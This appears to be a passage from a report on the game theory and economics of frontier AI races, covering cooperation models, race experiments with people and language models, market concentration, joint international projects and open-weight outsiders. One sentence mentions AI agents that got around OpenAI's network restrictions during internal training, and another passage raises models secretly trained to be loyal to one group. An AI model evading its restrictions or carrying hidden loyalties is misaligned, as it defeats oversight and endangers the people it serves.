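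Researchers disagree about which game describes frontier AI. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that it is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma. A company that speeds up while its rivals hold back may gain a decisive advantage, and one that holds back alone may lose its market for good. A company that expects to win might even prefer the race to a joint slowdown, but Dasdan argues that a catastrophe would hit the winner too. Dasdan doesn't claim to have proved any of this, and cites two works that point the other way. In a formal model by Abraham and colleagues (2025), AI development is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and an assurance game for others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a matter of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

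Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a war to stop the leader. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Its rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and it may lose control of AI that it built in a hurry.

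After these changes, racing and holding back have the same payoff when the rival holds back. When the rival races, racing still has a payoff of 1 and holding back 0, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. The payoff for racing alone has to fall a little below 3 before this becomes an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race as well.

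The argument fits states better than companies. The cut from 4 to 3 is based on doubts that AI can deliver lasting dominance over other countries, but a company can gain a great deal from coming first without dominating anyone.

Executives' statements suggest an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, Hassabis's company would use everyone else's pause to get ahead. However, a company planning to do that would also have good reason to give the same answer.

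### Keeping a promise because the game goes on

Companies can hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly and care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures how much they care as the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is lower for a company that is impatient or expects the game to end soon.

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again. Suppose both companies hold back until one of them notices the other racing, after which both race forever. The threat is believable, because racing is the best answer to a rival that races. A company that keeps its promise gets 3 in every period. If it cheats and the other notices after k periods, it gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ), so the promise holds if

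δ^k ≥ 0.5.

A discount factor of 0.5 is enough if detection takes one period. The companies need about 0.84 if it takes four periods and 0.94 if it takes twelve.

Suppose each period is a month, and each month there is a 20 percent chance that one developer wins outright and leaves nothing to compete for. The discount factor then can't be higher than 0.8, and the promise holds only if cheating is detected within three months. If the monthly chance is 10 percent, detection within six months is enough. An agreement therefore needs faster detection as the end of the race gets closer, which is also when the models are most dangerous.

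Detection can also be random, as with occasional inspections. Dasdan derives the exact condition for this case. With the same payoffs and a 25 percent chance of noticing the cheating in each period, the companies need a discount factor of at least 0.8. Detection takes four periods on average, but this threshold is slightly easier to meet than the 0.84 for a fixed delay of four periods, because a cheater might be caught immediately. The condition assumes no false alarms. In reality, a company might mistake a rival's new training method for cheating, which under this arrangement would start a permanent race.

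The theory of cartels extends the calculation to more than two companies. Suppose n equal firms agree to keep their price high and share a total profit of 1 per period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit until they notice, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. If the others take k periods to notice and the discount factor is δ, the cartel holds if δ^k is at least 1 − 1/n. If they notice after one period, δ has to be at least 1 − 1/n.

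| Firms | Discount factor needed, detection after 1 period | Discount factor needed, detection after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Only part of this applies to AI. A firm that cuts its price can take the whole market almost overnight, but a developer that secretly speeds up needs months to build a better model and may not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. That makes AI developers less tempted to cheat than the table suggests. But a price war hurts a cheater whenever it comes, while a developer with a large enough lead may be too far ahead for retaliation to hurt it by the time the others react. The others also might not carry out their threat to resume racing, because a renewed AI race would put them in danger too, whereas a price war costs them only money.

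### Adding a catastrophe

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race between two AI companies that can end in disaster. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning both research and institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits, and it generally becomes more likely the further AI gets ahead of safety. If the companies pause after passing the limit, the danger remains until safety catches up with the existing AI.

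Pacing means developing more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. In this model, companies that pace together advance at exactly speed g and run no risk, but they give up growth. A company's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a lower rate, β, as its rival's grows.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. The middle column below gives the cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

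| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, no threat can stop the companies from racing. A company that races forever sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger whether or not its rival races, and it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. Its rival can't push its payoff below that amount, and it prefers that amount to what it would earn by pacing. Both companies would rather race than pace together, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Their interests conflict with everyone else's, because in the model they lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted some of the harm to society.

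The middle range works like an assurance game. Both companies would rather slow down together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5 percent loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing can't last.

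The dispute over which game describes AI is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is. Two people can agree on everything about the companies' rivalry and still expect different games if one puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.8.

Pacing requires the leading company to wait while the follower races to catch up, though the leader may sprint a little further first. If capability is already far beyond safety, the leader never waits, because the lost growth and the danger during the wait would be too great. Pacing without an enforcer therefore has to start before capability gets that far ahead.

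Pacing is easier when companies are more patient. It is also easier when safety improves quickly, because companies then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.1 and 0.2. A company that pauses could likely move its researchers to safety work and make safety improve faster, but the model leaves this benefit out because it assumes safety improves at the same speed whatever the companies do.

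### What hidden models do to an agreement

AI companies have models they haven't released yet, so their rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A company that breaks the agreement can race unseen for the whole lag. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The rival can then race only at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

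At low hazard, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. In between, the longest lag it can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With the numbers above, plus a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula makes this lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Companies can therefore benefit from committing to shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators.

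In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know who is ahead, but those teams choose only once. When companies choose repeatedly, the same information also lets a company respond to cheating, so its rival has less to gain by cheating.

The lag probably understates the problem, because in this version of the model AI creates danger only after deployment. The agents that got around OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026 were running in internal training and tests.

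### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each develop at full speed until they stop permanently. Only further development creates danger, as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. After stopping, a company keeps earning from what it has already built.

Early in such a race, a bit more capability raises profits by a larger percentage than it raises the chance of disaster, so each company keeps going regardless of what its rival does. Later, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If companies see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends no earlier than a monopolist would stop and no later than a company would stop if its rival's technology stood still.

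Whether rivals can slow down together depends partly on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If a company learns much too late, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain. If it learns fairly quickly, every race ends, but each company wants to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The race therefore goes too far, on average by an amount at most proportional to the typical delay in detection.

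Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. They study a simplified case in which the companies would be willing to stop together from the beginning. With low trust, the companies always race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because a company loses less by waiting for proof. A company that would have stopped at once may then wait for its rival to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

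Real companies can restart after a pause, which weakens the signal a pause sends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where companies can restart, they can race forever when the hazard is in the middle range, even though each sees everything the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, perfect visibility rules out endless racing as long as there is a point at which a lone company would stop. Irreversibility probably explains much of the difference, though the two models also treat danger differently.

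### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had anonymous pairs play an online race for money, with each player acting as a technology company. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two unsafe players got 2 points each and two safe players got 1 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

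Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent. Mutual safety is therefore much better in the two riskier groups, but it is fragile because a single unsafe step against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that step raises the expected payoff from 59 points to 99.

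Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. They preregistered two main predictions, that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, although raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent cuts the expected payoff of two reckless players by three-quarters. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

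The result in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis and is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The rival's last move was a much stronger predictor. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe too. This matters for the repeated game because the threat to race in return deters cheating only if people carry it out.

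These results can show how people react to a rival, and they give some reason to doubt models in which players respond precisely to the size of a risk. They are weaker evidence about companies. Participants who took risks endangered only their own earnings, so the experiment had no shared catastrophe. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether weaker competition would have made people more careful. The players also couldn't talk to each other, and they had a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision. Company executives can take months to decide, ask for advice and negotiate, although they answer to investors who want them to win.

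### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with human players over the first five rounds of the same two-player game.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range.

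A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and an expected payoff only 17 percent.

Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the language models' share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. Because the models' choices depend largely on how the researchers describe the executive, those choices are a poor basis for predicting what a real company would do.

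Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against the theoretical models in which more competitors lead to less care, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

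## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Companies that watch one another can slow down together only under demanding conditions. Having fewer companies might be simpler. Some safety researchers favour a small number of developers, and several proposals call for a single project run by many countries. Opponents think a developer without rivals would be dangerous in itself.

### The case for fewer developers

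Vipra and Korinek present the case for having fewer developers without fully accepting it. They write that competition may push developers to skimp on safety research, so a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition because society would have more time to understand and regulate AI. They also cite safety researchers who think a few developers are easier to monitor than many. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that in a race with no finish line, the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to sacrifice safety for speed.

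In most of the formal models, rivals make developers hurry, but these models support having one developer more strongly than having a few. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53 percent. The same formula gives 5.8 percent for a single developer, which would behave like three developers under a common rule. In that model, a government that could impose a common rule would gain nothing more by merging the companies.

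A monopoly could also bring dangerous models sooner. Vipra and Korinek point out that monopoly profits would pay for bigger models, and that a dominant developer could pressure chip suppliers and the researchers it hires. But monopolies tend to sell less at higher prices, which would limit any harm from people using AI.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging all Western AGI developers into one. Forethought expects that this would reduce racing within the West, although teams inside the project might still compete. The race with China would continue. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for a pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and stopping at the crucial moment could be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. Forethought can't say which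 of these effects would be larger.

Fewer developers would be easier to inspect, because a regulator with only two companies to cover can send more people to each. However, some of the people best able to spot a dangerous practice work for rival developers, and a merger would remove their independence and their reason to speak up. OpenAI's disclosure of its 2026 incident led Anthropic to search its own records, which couldn't have happened if the two had been one company.

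But rivals don't currently check each other very thoroughly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to an agreement. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), they got as far as contracts and then dropped the plan.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect against theft and more money to protect them, but Forethought expects that it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

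A comfortable lead lets a developer wait but doesn't make it more willing to. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in early 2023 that they wanted to put safety first, which would be a reason to let them lead, but that the profit motive works against such promises. The top companies are also close together, so to create a comfortable leader, someone would have to speed one company up or hold the others back. Holding the others back would take roughly the same power as enforcing a common rule, and speeding one up would bring dangerous models sooner.

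### Rescue, shared failures and power

A protected developer may take more risk because it expects a rescue. Banks are a familiar example. If a government would have to rescue a failing bank, the bank keeps the profits from a gamble while taxpayers bear part of the losses. Suppose that releasing a model has an 80 percent chance of earning its developer $20 billion and a 20 percent chance of costing it $100 billion. The developer would lose $4 billion on average, so it doesn't release the model. If it expects the government to cover $60 billion of the loss, it would instead gain $8 billion on average, so it releases the model.

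A developer could become as hard to abandon as a large bank if hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on its models. But the argument covers only accidents that money can repair, since no government can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them. It also applies to several large developers, as it did to several large banks, so it is more an argument against depending on large developers than against having only one.

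Dependence also lets one company's errors spread to others. Vipra and Korinek point out that thousands of products that use the same model inherit its biases and weaknesses, and that an attacker who tampers with its training data can reach all of them.

Whether more developers would help depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each developer's model has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others. With one developer, there is a 5 percent chance that the flaw affects every user. With three developers of equal size, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one model is flawed, but only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are. The average share of users affected is 5 percent in both cases.

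If the flaw is one that customers can escape by switching to another model, three developers are clearly safer. If a single flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, three are almost three times as dangerous as one. I

 suspect much of the disagreement about the right number of developers comes from people having different failures in mind.

Real models are also less independent than those in this example, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Adding developers therefore protects users less than the arithmetic implies.

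Depending on one supplier can also mean depending on its government. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, in June 2026. The government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, but it used export controls, so American allies lost access as a side effect.

Large developers can also influence the rules that govern them. Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated market to increase lobbying because so much money is at stake, and they note that compliance costs are largely fixed, which favours big companies over small ones. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of debates within the industry, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia now make a similar argument against the kind of regulation that Anthropic proposes. Both have an interest in opposing it, since Meta would have to follow such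 rules and Nvidia sells chips to newcomers. Even so, regulatory capture undermines the argument about monitoring, because a regulator that watches only one company may come to depend on it for expertise.

Forethought's main objection to a single developer is that it could concentrate power. Such a developer wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so it could keep them for itself. It would also work closely with the government, and few outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly trained its models to be loyal to a particular person or group. These conditions would make a coup easier. Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

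Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of companies already decide who may work at the frontier. For example, an Anthropic policy, reversed after researchers complained, could have worsened a model's answers without telling users when they seemed to be training a competitor. Konwinski argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, and wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons where independent scientists could use frontier-scale computing power. Aviation and medicine did improve that way, but they could survive their early mistakes. The commons would intensify the race less than another company would, since Konwinski doesn't expect it to match the largest developers' budgets.

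In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also opposes leaving superintelligence to a few companies and wants as many people as possible to have general AI. But OpenAI is one of those few companies, and being able to use a model doesn't give people control over it.

### When customers pay for safety

If competition rewards safety, reducing the number of competitors could make AI more dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* explains when markets reward safety. Customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, and a company that harms them loses its reputation and may face lawsuits. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI model. Companies also have little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes.

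*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these incentives in a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to m competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Next, the firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly.

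A firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/S^β, where S = k + n^ρ.

S is the firm's level of safety. It combines k, the firm's own safety data, with n, the provider's data, which are less useful to any particular firm because ρ is between 0 and 1. The term b/S^β is the avoidable cost of accidents, and β measures how quickly it falls as safety improves. Each unit of data costs the firm λ. The firm keeps adding data until one more unit saves only as much as it costs, which happens at

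S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A is the amount by which the firm's profit rises when its cost per unit falls by 1. Part of that profit comes from customers the firm takes from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch firms, so the value of A that would maximise the industry's total profit is smaller. By Tsoy's formulas, the firm's A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times that value, where γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 to 1. Firms therefore invest more in safety than would be best for their combined profit.

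The table applies the formulas, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, to a market of fixed size in which firms do some safety training themselves.

| Competing firms | Safety compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety compared with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% higher | – |
| 5 | 53% higher | 17% lower |
| 10 | 100% higher | 33% lower |

More competition makes firms exceed the industry's optimum by more, yet each firm's product becomes less safe because each firm sells less and so gains less from making every sale safer. But the provider invests more when it has more customers, because one improvement to its model benefits all of them.

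Firms that invest more than the industry's optimum aren't necessarily investing too much. If the calculation also counts what consumers gain from the products, firms with γ = 0.5 invest too much only when there are at least eight of them. This calculation still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it earns money from safety only through its fees, and it must share the gain with each firm it bargains with. If it gets half of the gain under a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they make up the difference, so the product is no less safe but the industry pays more than necessary. If they do none, the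 provider's choice sets the level of safety for everyone. The provider invests less when it charges by the amount of text processed than when it charges a subscription, because usage fees discourage firms from using the model.

Regulation can raise safety in this model, but its effect depends on whether it applies to the firms or the provider. A minimum standard for the firms' products raises safety only if they don't already meet it, and the provider never responds by investing less. A minimum for the provider can raise its investment without making the products safer, because the firms cut their own investment by the same amount until they have none left to cut. The industry still saves money if the provider can do the work more cheaply. Fines for accidents and subsidies for safety data both increase investment. However, strict rules reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the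 market or lead firms not to use AI. Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces all these rules perfectly.

Tsoy's results don't show how many developers there should be. The model has only one developer, and the businesses that use that developer's product compete with each other. Someone could accept every result and still want a single developer with many competing customers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, for which the hazard externality makes the incentives weaker.

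### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that developers compete on safety as well as speed. He calls this a "Race to the Top." When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

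The mechanism needs several employers who want the same people, so a merger of the leading developers would end it. Amodei acknowledges that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If so, the rivalry left less time to develop the good practices that it spread.

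Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he has a stake in the answer. Some public events fit his account. The twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 may have been copying one another, but they may also have been preparing for new laws. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with close to an employee's access. The White House Accord recommended similar steps, and according to 龙, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a standards body that would support such evaluators. However, these companies were also dealing with a run of security incidents and a government building its first system for overseeing them.

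A better test would be whether companies that lost more recruits because they lacked a practice adopted it sooner. The test should also account for how much of a burden each practice is. Publishing a framework is a small burden. Letting a rival probe an unreleased model is a larger one, and OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their plan to do so. The race to the top may therefore work well for precautions that are popular or easy to adopt, but poorly for going slower, which is a heavy burden and the precaution that matters most in the formal models.

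### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to concentrate development if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

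Altman's principles of April 2026 don't include this promise. In them, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. It's unclear whether the promise still holds. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. OpenAI had also agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the charter, which describes the principles the company will use to pursue its mission. The agreement requires OpenAI to give notice before it changes that mission, but doesn't list changes to the charter among those that require notice.

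OpenAI's promise to help a leading competitor could work only if one project were clearly ahead. If three companies are within weeks of one another, each may have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and none has an obvious duty to help the others. OpenAI would also have to judge whether its competitor deserved help, probably without seeing its unreleased models, and could always conclude that the competitor was not careful enough.

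Helping would be difficult even after that decision. OpenAI would have to move researchers and computing power to a rival while it still owed money to suppliers and investors, and competition law might forbid some forms of help. The California agreement removes one obstacle by requiring the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides on safety and security. A committee of the parent nonprofit can also halt a model's release. But these checks wouldn't bind a rival that received OpenAI's researchers and computing power.

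A believable promise from OpenAI to help a rival could still make the race safer. A rival that hoped for this help would have a reason to show that it was careful, and OpenAI would have less reason to rush if it could accept the rival's victory.

### One project for many countries

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said it had always been "my dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). People often call this idea a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes that countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, but isn't sure that this is the right plan overall.

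Not every proposal with that name would reduce the number of developers. The European project that the think tank CFG proposes would add one. Chatham House describes a version that would leave the existing companies separate. Instead of building its own models, it would arrange access to theirs and test them.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had talked to OpenAI's employees about a joint project. By 龙's account, Altman preferred an international agency that enforces safety standards. The alternatives were to merge the main developers, or to let one company use its lead to take away everyone else's computing power, which Altman called obviously bad. Altman also said that OpenAI couldn't give ground to its competitors for now, so even a chief executive who takes a merger seriously is unlikely to give ground first.

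Governments could force the companies together by nationalising them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety. A country that nationalised its developers would end distributed governance there unless courts, legislators and outside evaluators kept real power over the project. It also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

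Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project meant to avoid control by any one country, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations outside the project without its permission. Countries that cooperated without joining would get a share of the profits, and countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

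The US would hold 52 percent of the votes, the other eight founders 15 percent, and other countries and investors the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US could block them but not make them alone. If every share carried a vote, the US and all the other founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision.

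The plan depends on nearly every country with advanced chips taking part and on inspectors being able to find large secret training runs. It also needs the US to accept limits on a technology in which it leads. Forethought thinks the US might agree in exchange for money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The plan's author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to keep AI under control.

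Responsibility could stay distributed inside such a project if different members actually held different powers. Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted model among the founders, so that no country could take it and leave, and giving all of them access to switches that shut down the data centres. These powers would exist only because the members had agreed to them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers internal checks weaker than competition, because a company that ignores its customers can lose them to a rival, while a project without rivals could ignore its own rules without consequence.

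The switches are the most important check and the one the US is least likely to accept. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that each founder own part of the chips and be able to destroy only that part. If the US owned half and the other eight founders split the rest equally, each of those eight could stop about 6 percent of the project's computing power.

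## Open-weight models and foreign developers outside an agreement

An agreement among the leading developers doesn't bind anyone who stays out. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are all American, and China isn't among the nine founders of the international project Forethought proposes. The benefit of the leaders' caution therefore depends on what outsiders can build and how soon.

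### One careless outsider

To use invented numbers, suppose five careful developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^5, or 95.1 percent, so the overall risk is 4.9 percent. Adding a developer outside the agreement with a 10 percent chance lowers the probability of avoiding a catastrophe to 0.951 × 0.9, or 85.6 percent, and raises the overall risk to 14.4 percent.

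| What changes | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4% |
| The five careful developers halve their risk | 12.2% |
| The five careful developers eliminate their risk | 10.0% |
| The outsider halves its risk | 9.7% |
| The outsider becomes as careful as the others | 5.9% |

The outsider would reduce overall risk more by halving its own risk than the other five developers would by eliminating theirs. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful developer has the most effect on overall risk.

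Leicht and Singer (2026) go further in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warning that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer defects from a slowdown. This overstates the remaining risk if the developers' risks are independent. If all six developers each carried a 10 percent risk, the overall risk would be 47 percent, and making five of them careful would remove more than two-thirds of it. The warning would be right if the defector's speed made the others race too, or if all six models shared a flaw that would cause the same disaster whichever developer triggered it.

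Misuse closely follows the weakest-link pattern, because a criminal needs only one capable model without safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes how an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so stricter safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic would have made no difference.

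Other dangers depend mainly on the leaders, at least at first. A developer six months behind can't lose control of a kind of AI that it can't yet build, and it can't use the world's most capable model to seize power. But outsiders reach the same capability later, possibly without having learned how to handle it. The leaders can use that time to prepare. Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In cybersecurity, for example, a developer can use a strong model to find and repair software flaws before anyone can exploit them with a downloaded model.

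### How capability spreads

The most direct route is an open-weight release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, monitor its use or make them install a safer version. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. For one leading Chinese model, this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into other products, so customers may not know which model they are using.

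Developers can also learn from models that they can't download. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. It pays for the answers, but not for the research that made them possible. The Committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers collecting answers from American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic also blames unauthorised distillation for the shrinking gap. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, since it loses sales to cheap copies and wants tighter export controls.

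Published methods spread capability more slowly, but to more people. A paper that explains a successful training method saves its readers from repeating the failed experiments behind it. As costs fall, developers who couldn't afford to compete earlier can enter. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $60 million four years later.

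A developer can block the first two routes by keeping its best model private. But it then gives up revenue, and outsiders can't see what it has built.

### How far behind the outsiders are

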